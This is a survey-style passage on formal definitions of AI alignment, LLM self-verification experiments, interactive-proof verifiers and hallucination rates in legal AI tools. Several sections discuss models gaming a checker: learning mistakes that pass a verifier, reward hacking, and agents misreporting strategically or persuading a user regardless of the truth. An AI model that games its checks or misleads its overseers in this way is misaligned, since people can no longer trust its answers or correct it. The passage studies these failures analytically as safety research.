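*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) defines alignment using a *judge*, a program that reads an input and a model's output and returns true or false. A model is aligned if the judge returns true for every input. By Rice's theorem, no general verifier can determine whether an arbitrary model is aligned in this sense. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) conclude that results including Rice's theorem rule out 100% guarantees of security.

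The theorem concerns a single method that must work for every program, so it doesn't show this for any particular model. A deployed LLM is one program with a maximum length for its prompts and answers. If it always takes the most probable token, somebody could in principle run it on every prompt and show each answer to the judge. Melo and colleagues point out that inputs of $L$ bits require $2^L$ checks, which is a finite number, so the question is decidable.

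The obstacle is sheer size, as it was for a table of correct answers to every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ prompts of exactly ten tokens, and a computer that made $10^{18}$ checks a second would need about $3 \times 10^{24}$ years. (A model with ordinary sampling needs no check, since it can produce any text, including some that the judge rejects.)

Melo and colleagues reply that checking a finite computer would take a much bigger one, which would itself need checking, and so on. This is a fair objection to trying every input, but it doesn't apply to proofs, which can be far shorter than a list of cases. One of their own examples is a program that forces its output to lie between 0 and 1, and a one-line proof establishes this for every input.

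### Building safety in

That example illustrates their recommendation to build systems from parts with proven properties instead of testing an arbitrary system afterwards. In their simplest design, the system includes the judge, which checks each answer the model produces. If the judge rejects an answer, the system returns a prepared one that the judge is known to accept. For questions about birthplaces, the judge might consult a register, and the prepared answer might be "I don't know".

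The combined system passes its own judge on every input, whatever the model does. This guarantee requires a judge fast enough to run each time and an acceptable fallback for every input, and a system that constantly falls back would be useless. Above all, somebody has to write the judge. Melo and colleagues call this the main practical difficulty and leave it aside, so their definition assumes that the intentions it is supposed to enforce have already been specified.

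The design is weaker for agents, which act repeatedly. A judge that approves any payment under $100 would approve a thousand of them in a row. Melo and colleagues recognise that judging outputs one at a time guarantees nothing about a loop, and propose that every system be guaranteed to stop after a limited number of steps. They say this also makes alignment decidable, but that is true only if input length is also limited. For example, a program could take a number $n$, run a second program for $n$ steps, and print "Chicago" if the second program has stopped by then and "Baltimore" otherwise. The first program always stops, but deciding whether it prints "Chicago" for any $n$ means deciding whether the second program ever stops, which is undecidable in general.

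Gumbau Mezquita objects to the same proposal on different grounds. He accepts that one can check a single fixed, finite system exhaustively, though this is infeasible in the worst case. But he argues that a system that rewrites itself may become a different system, so the guarantee must cover all possible finite configurations. By a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, no algorithm can certify that in general. This requirement is stronger than a developer needs, because a system with limited memory can reach only finitely many configurations, even if there are far too many to check.

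He also applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. For a broad class of modification rules, he proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its status as aligned or unaligned will stay the same after the next modification. He then concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program *already known to be aligned* will remain so. This doesn't follow, and his own example contradicts it. In that example, a program is aligned if it answers every input, and each modification produces a program that answers at most one. Every aligned program therefore predictably becomes unaligned. The undecidability comes from programs whose present status is unknown.

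The conclusion does hold for some other rules, such as one under which the new version works only if the old one would print a certain word on some input. A developer can avoid such rules. Gumbau Mezquita notes that his theorem may not apply if the system can choose only from a small, fixed set of changes, at some cost to its ability to improve. If every permitted change leaves the judge and the fallback in place, the original guarantee survives. (Specifications for whole systems are the subject of a later section.)

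### An average score for behaviour

A judge that returns only true or false treats one rude sentence like a thousand dangerous ones. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, use a graded measure. For each kind of behaviour, such as politeness or honesty, a function $B$ gives every sentence a score from −1 to +1. The model's score on a prompt $x$ is the average over the sentences $s$ that it might produce:

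$$B_{\mathbb{P}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathbb{P}(\cdot \mid x)}[B(s)]$$

Aligning a model then means raising its average score. This average is the first term of the reward objective when $B$ is the reward, so Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies if an imperfect scorer replaces the true one.

An average score can hide rare failures. Suppose every sentence one model writes scores 0.99, while 99.9% of another model's sentences score a perfect 1 and the rest score −1, the worst possible. The second model has the higher average, 0.998, but would write a thousand of the worst possible sentences in every million. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that the 0.1% of a test that a model fails is more informative than its 99.9% score, because a safety claim has to rule out those failures. Wolf and colleagues prove that, under their framework's assumptions, some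 prompts can still trigger an undesired behaviour if training makes it rarer without removing it.

The measure could instead be the lowest average over all prompts. That would suit a safety claim better, but finding it by brute force again means going through the $10^{50}$ prompts.

Wolf and colleagues assume a "ground truth" score for every sentence but don't say whose judgement it records. Their scoring function $B$ also takes only the sentence as input, so "Yes" gets the same score as a reply to "Is Baltimore in Maryland?", where it is harmless, and to "Should I double my dose?", where it may be dangerous. Letting $B$ depend on the prompt as well would fix this.

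Alignment can also be defined by a model's most probable answer. *Towards a Probabilistic Framework for Analyzing and Improving LLM-Enabled Software* (Baldonado, Bonomo-Braberman and Braberman, 2025) groups outputs that mean the same thing and calls a model aligned on an input if the most probable meaning is correct. The toy model is aligned in this sense at all three temperatures, even though it often names the wrong city.

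Baldonado and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash translate descriptions of 62 small programs into formal conditions, 30 times each. The model was aligned on 49 of the programs, and adding a step that first sorted the parts of each description raised this to 58. They were most concerned about the remaining errors where the model gave the same wrong meaning most of the time, because a consistency check would miss them. In this definition, the intentions are those of the programmers who wrote the reference conditions, so the definition is easy to apply but limited to tasks that have such references.

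### Agreement between people and AI systems

The definitions so far compare a model with a fixed standard. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) instead studies people and AI systems that exchange information until they agree. The later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), considers $N$ agents, human or artificial, and $M$ tasks. Each task has up to $D$ possible states of the world and an objective $f_j$ that assigns each state a value between 0 and 1.

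The agents begin with different beliefs about which state is the true one. They send each other messages and update their beliefs. They are aligned if, for every task $j$ and every pair of agents $i$ and $k$,

$$\Pr\big(\,|E_i[f_j] - E_k[f_j]| \le \varepsilon_j\,\big) > 1 - \delta_j$$

where $E_i[f_j]$ is agent $i$'s estimate of the objective after the exchange. For example, the objective might be the safety of a drug for a patient who may or may not have an allergy. A doctor who suspects the allergy estimates 0.3, and an AI system that knows nothing of it estimates 0.9. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, they must exchange enough information to bring the two estimates within 0.05 of each other.

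Nayebi suggests that in current training, the tasks correspond to goals such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy, and the messages correspond to ratings and safety flags. The bounds below omit constant factors. In them, $\nu$ measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are the tolerances.

| Kind of exchange | Cost |
|---|---|
| Any exchange | at least $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits |
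| Beliefs must end less than half as far apart as they began | at least $MN^2(\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon))$ bits |
| Agents first construct shared starting beliefs, and each bit has a limited influence | at least $MN^2(D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon))$ bits |
| Nayebi's own procedure | at most $MN^2D + M^3N^7/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ messages |

The lower bounds apply to the worst case. For some objectives and starting beliefs, no exchange of the given kind can use less communication. Doubling the number of values doubles the first bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Greater precision has a smaller effect, since halving $\varepsilon$ adds only 1 to the base-2 logarithm.

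The number of states, $D$, can matter far more. If every ten-token prompt is a separate state, $D$ is $10^{50}$, and the guarantee for Nayebi's procedure is unattainable in practice even for one person and one AI system. The lower bound that includes $D$ applies only to certain kinds of exchange, so a different kind might avoid this dependence on $D$.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. The first bound supports this only if the number of values, $M$, is enormous, because linear growth in $M$ is not usually called intractable. The bound also assumes worst-case starting beliefs. A model that has read trillions of tokens of human writing may start with beliefs much closer to its users', and the bound can't be used to estimate how much disagreement remains.

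The practical advice is more convincing. Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small list of values and concentrating tests where errors would be most serious. Agents with limited computing power have to learn about the states by sampling them, and random samples miss rare disasters. If a dangerous situation occurs once in a million prompts, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing it. Nayebi calls the resulting failures "reward hacking" and describes them as globally inevitable. Skalse and colleagues define hacking differently, and under their definition two rewards can be hackable even if the developer has tested every state.

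This definition represents people's intentions more visibly than the others do, because people are among the agents. But all the agents share the same objective $f_j$ and differ only in their beliefs about the world. The definition therefore doesn't fit two doctors who know every fact about a patient and still disagree about whether a longer life is worth the pain of treatment. It can represent a single user's wishes as an unknown part of the state, which the AI system has to learn. With two users, somebody must first decide how the objective combines their wishes.

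Agreement also doesn't make the agreed estimate correct. If the AI system persuades the doctor that the drug is safe, the condition holds whether or not the patient has the allergy. The condition also doesn't require the system to act on the agreed estimate. Nayebi describes the setting as a best case, with rational agents and no adversary, and argues that strategic misreporting can only make alignment harder. This best-case assumption is reasonable for the lower bounds, but it means that agreement in this sense is no evidence of safety if an agent may be lying.

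In their position paper *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues include the representation of diverse human values in their requirements for alignment. They propose a trilemma, arguing that no system trained on human feedback can at once represent diverse values closely, remain computationally feasible, and withstand both attacks and changes in its inputs. Representation is a separate requirement because a model can maximise an averaged reward while ignoring a minority's preferences. For example, if 60% of raters prefer blunt answers and 40% prefer gentle ones equally strongly, a model that maximises the average with no penalty for drifting from its starting point will always be blunt.

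Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey defines alignment by benefit instead of agreement. A group of systems is aligned if each member gains at least as much from working together as it would if any subset acted selfishly. This definition counts the AI system's benefit alongside everyone else's, and it requires each member to have a stable idea of what benefits it. Brcic and Yampolskiy doubt that humans do, since people accept short-term suffering for later gains, as in sport. A runner may ask a coaching program in the evening to insist on a run at six the next morning, then tell it to stop when it does.

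## When a model checks its own answers

Melo and colleagues' design in the previous section needs a judge that decides whether each answer is acceptable, and for most questions nobody has written one. The easiest substitute is self-verification, which means asking the model whether its own answer is right. Several groups have tried to work out when this helps.

### The politicians born in Chicago

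González and Nori represent self-verification as two Hex diagrams joined end to end. The first goes from the user's problem to an answer, and the second goes from that answer to a verdict on it. The same LLM supplies the model's route through both diagrams.

They illustrated this with two prompts to GPT-4. The first asked for 20 politicians born in Chicago, followed by a second list of the cities where they were born. GPT-4 gave only ten names, and "Chicago, Illinois" for all ten. The second prompt supplied the same names and asked where each person was born. This time GPT-4 placed four of them elsewhere:

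| Politician | Same prompt | Separate prompt | Actual birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nancy Pelosi | Chicago | Baltimore | Baltimore |
| Bobby Rush | Chicago | Albany, Georgia | Albany, Georgia |
| Timuel Black | Chicago | Birmingham, Alabama | Birmingham, Alabama |
| John W. E. Thomas | Chicago | Springfield, Illinois | Montgomery, Alabama |
| The other six | Chicago | Chicago | Chicago |

Thomas, the first Black member of the Illinois legislature, was born into slavery in Alabama. The separate prompt was therefore right that he was not born in Chicago, but it gave the wrong city. Its verdicts on the other nine people were also right. González and Nori's commentary lists only Pelosi, Rush and Black as born elsewhere. In Hex's terms, the second diagram commutes for Thomas if the user compares yes-or-no verdicts, but not if the user compares cities. Someone who used the check to correct the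 first list would replace one hallucination about Thomas with another.

The two prompts differ in wording as well as in the number of calls. The first described the politicians as born in Chicago, as did the heading of the list GPT-4 had just written, while the second never mentioned Chicago. Either difference could explain the improvement. Asking "Were these people born in Chicago?" in a fresh call would have helped to separate the two explanations. González and Nori call the example just an illustration, and cite a 2023 experiment in which separate prompts for planning and carrying out a check also worked better than a combined one.

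### Why the diagram cannot justify the checker

González and Nori also claim that the joined diagram provides a theoretical justification for the evidence that self-verification improves accuracy, because accuracy follows if the diagram commutes. But the second half commutes only if the model's verdict is correct. They therefore assume that the checker is reliable, when the question is whether a model that has just made a mistake can check itself reliably.

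The diagram is also a poor fit for the purpose of checking. On the exact route, the first query returns a correct list and the second returns the verdict "correct". If GPT-4 writes a faulty list and then rightly rejects it, its route ends in "incorrect", so the two routes disagree and the diagram doesn't commute. If GPT-4 approves the faulty list, the diagram still doesn't commute, because the list in the middle is wrong. Hex therefore puts a caught error and a missed one in the same class. The joined diagram commutes only when the first answer was right, in which case the check was unnecessary.

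### What a fallible checker adds

Probabilities describe the situation better. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability $p$, and its checker accepts right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. The share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

If $p$ = 70%, $a$ = 90% and $b$ = 20%, then out of 100 answers the checker accepts 63 of the 70 right ones and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. So 63 of the 69 accepted answers, or 91%, are right. But the checker also rejects 7 right answers.

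If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the formula gives $p$, so the check achieves nothing. Even a checker that approves 90% of right answers doesn't help if it also approves 90% of wrong ones. A model that has learned a false birthplace may well approve its own mistake, because the answer and the verdict come from the same stored information. If $b$ exceeds $a$, the formula gives less than $p$, so checking makes the results worse.

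Accuracy also depends on what the program does with rejected answers. If it replies "I don't know" whenever the checker rejects an answer, 91% of the answers it does give are right. The SimpleQA experiment's method of answering twice and abstaining when the answers disagree works this way. If the program instead tries again until the checker accepts, the result depends on how the model's errors are distributed. If the model has a 70% chance of being right on every question, 91% of the final answers are again right. But if the model always gets the same 70% of questions right and the other 30% wrong, final accuracy falls back to 70%. On each question the model always gets wrong, the checker rejects four answers on average and then accepts the fifth.

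### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a quantity for the benefit of checking. Let $J(f)$ be the average score of a model $f$, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A verifier $g$ gives each answer a weight, for example 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. Multiplying the model's probabilities by these weights, and rescaling them for each prompt so that they add up to 1, gives a new distribution $f[w_g]$. The *generation–verification gap* is the improvement:

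$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w_g]) - J(f)$$

In self-verification, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. On a single prompt, the gap equals the covariance between weight and score, divided by the average weight, so it is positive exactly when the verifier tends to give better answers more weight. In the example where every question has a 70% chance of a right answer, the covariance is 0.63 − 0.69 × 0.7 = 0.147. Dividing by 0.69 gives a gap of 0.213, the difference between 91.3% and 70%. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room for improvement and is 0.213/0.3, or 71%, in this example.

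The weights only choose between different answers to the same prompt, so the gap measures how much retrying helps. It is zero for the model that always gets some questions right and always gets the rest wrong. Yet if that model abstained whenever it rejected its own answer, the accuracy of its remaining answers would rise from 70% to 91%. A model's verdicts can therefore be useful even when the gap is zero.

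Song and colleagues measured the gap on base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers to each question and one verdict on each answer. On school mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from checking themselves. With some ways of asking for a verdict, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. When one model checked another's answers, a larger verifier widened the gap and a larger generator narrowed it, presumably because stronger models make subtler mistakes.

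Two other tasks gave less predictable results. The table shows percentages for three sizes of the Qwen-2 model, on factual questions from a set called Natural Questions and on sudoku puzzles with a 4 × 4 grid:

| Model size (parameters) | Factual accuracy | Factual gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.87 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.09 | 0.79 | 2.09 | −0.07 |
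| 72 billion | 41.45 | 0.28 | 8.82 | 16.99 |

Song and colleagues had expected the factual result, because a model either has the relevant fact or doesn't, so checking adds little. The sudoku result is more surprising. Solving large sudokus is computationally hard, while a simple program can check a completed grid. Yet only the largest models they tested gained anything from checking their own answers. A task's complexity determines what the best possible program could do, and a trained network can fall far short of that at both solving and checking.

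### Training on answers the model approves

A developer can also train the model on the answers it accepted and repeat the process, a procedure called self-improvement. If the trained model comes within $\varepsilon$ of the filtered distribution's score, one round improves $J$ by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$.

Song and colleagues found that the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the size of the model. The models' answers also became less varied. After training, the models were more likely than before to produce a right answer in a few attempts, but less likely to produce one in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models rejected rare but correct answers and so settled on wrong ones. In the first round, the two smaller models improved by more than the gap predicted, because training had also taught them to put their answers in the required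 format.

Audrey Huang and colleagues' 2025 "sharpening" account of self-improvement uses the model's own probability for a whole response as the verifier's score. A model is sharpened if, on nearly all prompts, it gives nearly all its probability to the highest-scoring response. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable of all possible responses is hard. Training can therefore make the model better at producing the responses it already scores highest, without any new information. Song and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues proved that training on filtered samples is an optimal way to do this under certain coverage conditions. Roughly, the original model must produce the highest-scoring response often enough for the developer to find it. If that response has a probability of one in a thousand, finding it takes about a thousand samples.

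In the toy model, sharpening would raise "Baltimore" from 53.4% towards 100%, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to zero. If "Chicago" were the most probable answer, sharpening would make the model give the wrong city every time. The theory shows how efficiently training can amplify a model's preferences, but this increases accuracy only if the preferred answers are right.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

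The best-known negative results come from Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They objected to the common assumption that checking an answer should be easier for a model than solving the problem. They argued that the computational difficulty of the two tasks is irrelevant if an LLM works mainly by approximate retrieval of what it has read.

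They gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds:

- In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.
- In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match.
- Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges a set of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the names of the actions and objects disguised.

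In the self-checking condition, GPT-4 proposed a solution, criticised it in a separate call and tried again, until it approved a solution or reached the limit of 15 rounds. In other conditions, a conventional program checked the solutions. The first four columns of figures show the percentage of problems solved:

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program gives yes-or-no feedback | Program checks 15 fresh attempts | Correct solutions that GPT-4 rejected |
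|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 68 | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 97.1% |

Self-checking lowered the score on every task except Blocksworld. When the program rejected an answer, asking GPT-4 the original question again, with no mention of earlier failures, worked about as well as telling it that the answer was wrong. Most of the benefit evidently came from having many guesses and a reliable way to recognise a good one.

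The last column comes from a separate test, in which GPT-4 judged prepared solutions. It judged graph colourings with 72.4% accuracy, but 382 of the 500 colourings were wrong, so a program that rejected every one would have scored 76.4%. For Mystery Blocksworld, its accuracy was 79.6%, barely above the 79.4% for rejecting everything. A checker can therefore have high accuracy and still be useless. GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of the correct colourings and 6.5% of the incorrect ones, so $b$ was larger than $a$. If those rates applied to its own colourings, 16% of which were right, only about 11% of the ones it accepted would be right.

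These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the four newer models in the SimpleQA experiment did benefit from comparing their own answers when errors carried a penalty. Distinguishing the two error rates is still useful for testing newer models.

### Training a model to judge

A model may be a poor judge of its own answers simply because nobody trained it to judge them well. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training the same three Qwen2.5 models. In the first, the model solved mathematics problems, and a program rewarded it when its answer matched a reference. In the second, the model also produced solutions but was rewarded only for correctly judging whether a solution was right. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so approving or rejecting everything would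 earn only half the available rewards.

The first two columns below give average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The other three show how accurately each model judged solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model size (parameters) | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
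|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems barely helps a model judge solutions, whereas learning to judge solutions also improves its problem solving. Results from the smaller models support this, but training the largest model to solve problems raised its judging accuracy by 4.4 points, almost as much as training it to judge did. The asymmetry may therefore shrink with size. Training to judge also led to some losses that the averages don't show. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the largest model scored 11.7% after training to judge and 18.1% after training to solve.

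After training to judge, the largest model used an average of 1,152 tokens per problem, compared with 4,458 after training to solve. Chen and colleagues suggest that it had learned to check its work only when something had gone wrong. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions and asked the models to continue from there. The model trained to judge recovered more often than either the untrained model or the one trained to solve.

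Alternating between the two kinds of training gave average accuracies of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes. This beat training only to solve at every size. It also beat training only to judge, except for the 3-billion-parameter model, where the two were almost equal. The experiments cover only small models and mathematics, and the extra training requires more computation.

In this experiment, "self-verification" describes only what the model does after training. It learned to verify from solutions labelled by a program that had the reference answers. This probably explains why the model could keep improving over 1,000 training steps, while Song and colleagues' models stopped improving after two or three rounds of learning from their own verdicts. For questions without reference answers, a developer would need another source of labels or have to hope that the skill carries over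 from mathematics.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Self-verification is harder for factual questions, because there is usually nothing to work out. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied such questions by inventing 150 facts, for example that a substance named "Hoibalbali" cures a disease named "Blue Striped Axzazari". They wrote ten versions of each fact and trained eight open models on these sentences, two sizes from each of four families. They then tested whether each model could answer questions about the facts, and whether it could accept correct answers and reject incorrect ones.

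All the models learned to verify the invented facts before they could produce them. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented facts fell sharply, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. After training on sentences that gave a new answer without stating that the old one was wrong, the models gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both answers when asked to verify them.

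Davidson and colleagues tested whether commercial models behave similarly by asking them about real events from 2002 to 2024, including share prices and basketball scores. For NBA games around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Suppose the model checks a correct and an incorrect score for the same game separately. If the two verdicts are independent, it accepts only the correct score 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), only the incorrect one 2.4% of the time, both about 10% of the time and neither about 18% of the time. More reasoning effort did not close the gap between recall and verification.

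These results do not necessarily contradict Song and colleagues' near-zero gap on factual questions, because the two papers use the same name for different measures. Davidson and colleagues mainly compare accuracy at verifying with accuracy at answering. Random guessing gives the right verdict half of the time but almost never gives the right basketball score, so the 84% for verifying and the 50% for answering are not directly comparable. To account for this, Davidson and colleagues also define a corrected measure, which subtracts the highest accuracy achievable by giving the same verdict every time. For the basketball scores, it is 0.34, lower than the 0.50 for answering.

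A more important difference is where the candidate answers come from. Alice supplies the right score, so the model only has to recognise it. When a model checks its own answers, all of its attempts may be wrong, and even a perfect verifier could then only reject them. The model is also likely to make the mistakes that it finds most plausible. If the basketball error rates applied to GPT-5.4's own guesses, checking would raise its accuracy on accepted answers from 50% to 87%. But the wrong scores in the test were ones the researchers had altered, and the model may find its own wrong guesses harder to reject. Davidson and colleagues did not test how well models select among their own answers.

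The update result suggests that if a medical guideline changes and the model has read both versions, it might approve an answer based on either one.

### Proving an answer to someone else

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) use a separate program, the verifier, to judge a model's answers. A person has written the verifier and proved it reliable, and the model must convince it that an answer is correct. The method comes from interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a weaker *verifier* by answering its questions.

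In a standard illustration, a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks the friend whether they were swapped. The friend can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

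Amit and colleagues assume that each question $x$ has one correct answer, $F(x)$. The verifier $V$ must satisfy two conditions:

- **Completeness.** There is an honest prover that, for every question $x$, always convinces $V$ of the correct answer $F(x)$.
- **Soundness.** For every question $x$, every wrong answer $y$ and every prover, however powerful, $V$ accepts $y$ with probability at most $s$.

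In the illustration, $s$ is about one in a million. These properties of the verifier hold for every question. The model's *verifiability* is the probability that $V$ accepts its answer to a question drawn from some distribution. A model is $\beta$-self-proving if this probability is at least $\beta$. Since $V$ accepts wrong answers with probability at most $s$, such a model answers correctly with probability at least $\beta - s$.

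Their experiment concerned the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and a model can prove it by supplying the coefficients −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that

$$84 \times (-1) + 30 \times 3 = 6$$

The first check shows that 6 is a common divisor. The second shows that none is larger, because any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left side, and therefore 6. No coefficients can make a wrong answer pass both checks, so $s$ is zero. Bézout's identity guarantees that suitable coefficients exist for every pair of numbers, which gives completeness. The prover sends a single message, and the verifier asks no questions.

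Amit and colleagues trained a small network of 6.3 million parameters in four ways and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards when the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to prove its answers was much harder for the network than learning to give correct ones. With the second method, it gave the right answer but no valid proof for 38.5% of the pairs. Adding steps from Euclid's algorithm, the usual procedure for finding the greatest common divisor, removed most of the gap between correct answers and valid proofs.

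A user has to choose between a model that is right 99.8% of the time but doesn't show which answers are wrong, and one that proves 96% of its answers and leaves the user to discard the rest. The second is better when an undetected error is much more harmful than a missing answer. For an isolated calculation of this kind, a conventional program does better than both, so the experiment is best read as a test of whether networks can learn to produce proofs.

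The third method rewards a model whenever the verifier accepts. Amit and colleagues point out that developers now widely use a version of this, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Chen and colleagues' training is an example. Ordinarily, however, developers use the verifier only during training. The finished model answers new questions without being checked, so soundness no longer protects the user.

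### A verdict and a proof

The two approaches differ most in practice when somebody optimises against the checker. In the earlier example, the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers, averaged over the mistakes the model happened to make. If a developer then trains the model to produce answers that the checker accepts, it may learn to make the kinds of mistakes that pass. If the acceptance rate for wrong answers rises from 20% to 90%, the share of accepted answers that are right drops from 91% back to 70%. This is the problem with proxy rewards described in the previous section. Soundness rules it out because the bound $s$ holds for every wrong answer and every prover, including one trained to deceive the verifier.

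Even with soundness, the probability that an accepted answer is wrong can be much higher than $s$. Suppose $s$ is 1%, the model is right on only 1% of very hard questions, and it proves 90% of its right answers. If wrong answers pass as often as the bound allows, more than half of the accepted answers are wrong. Repeating the protocol with fresh random questions remedies this, since three independent repetitions reduce $s$ to one in a million.

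The guarantee is limited to questions for which someone can write a verifier. In principle many questions qualify, since every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory has an interactive proof. Programs that check mathematical proofs line by line are verifiers of the same kind. But Amit and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, and no calculation can establish where Nancy Pelosi was born. A program could check the digital signature on a birth certificate, but that would prove only that a registry had issued the document, and the user would still have to trust the registry.

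One response is to train the verifier as well. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) does this, noting that self-proving models rely on hand-written verifiers. A learned verifier could cover questions for which nobody can write one, but it can also make mistakes, and it may not follow the protocol, even a sound one. A human verifier can fail in the same ways. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies someone who questions a model about its answer before accepting it, and points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly. A doctor or lawyer who reviews a model's answer may skip a step or misread a reply, so $s$ depends on that person's error rate, which has to be measured.

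## Error guarantees in medicine and law

Lawyers and doctors who use an LLM are expected to check its answers, so they need to know how often it is wrong and how hard its errors are to spot. In both fields, researchers have had experts grade outputs using definitions written for the task. A statistical method called conformal prediction can turn these graded examples into a guarantee about new answers.

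### Correctness and groundedness

A legal research tool has to support its statements with citations. It can therefore misstate the law, or state the law correctly but cite a case that doesn't support the statement. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, grade these errors separately. *Correctness* is whether the response is true and relevant, and *groundedness* is whether its citations support it. A response is a hallucination if it is incorrect or *misgrounded*, meaning that it cites a source that doesn't support it. The table applies this to replies to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

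| Reply | Label | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which recognised the right | Correct and grounded | No |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Yes |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | No, but incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Yes |
| "I cannot answer that" | Refusal | No, but incomplete |

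A misgrounded reply makes a false claim about a source, so it would also be a hallucination under the reference-world definition if the reference world includes the court reports.

Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before testing. Eighty were general research questions, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion. In spring 2024 they put the questions to three commercial tools that search a legal database and pass the results to an LLM. They graded every response by hand, and an independent grader agreed with the original label on 85.4% of a sample of 48 responses.

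| Tool | Accurate (correct and grounded) | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17–19% |

(The paper's introduction gives Westlaw's accuracy as 42%. The last figure in the table is a range because the text says only that the rate was over one in six.)

Ask Practical Law AI appears to hallucinate about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but only because it answers so few questions. Excluding incomplete responses, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinations, compared with nearly half for each of the other two tools.

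Longer responses are also more likely to count as hallucinations, because a single false statement makes the whole response one. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If Lexis+ AI's errors were spread evenly over its words, answers as long as Westlaw's would contain an error about 31% of the time, so length explains only part of the gap in hallucination rates.

The same researchers also tested GPT-4 without a legal database. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives its hallucination rate as 43%. The comparison probably favors the commercial tools, because the prompt told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discourages abstention. All these rates are for 2024 products. LLRX reports that newer models generally do better, but no one seems to have published a repeat of the test on current versions of the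 tools.

### What a vendor can truthfully claim

LexisNexis advertised its Lexis+ AI tool as providing "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Magesh and colleagues found that this is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. When they asked the tool about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it cited a real case in which a different judge had written the opinion. If only invented cases count as hallucinations, this answer contains none, and neither would the answers of a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

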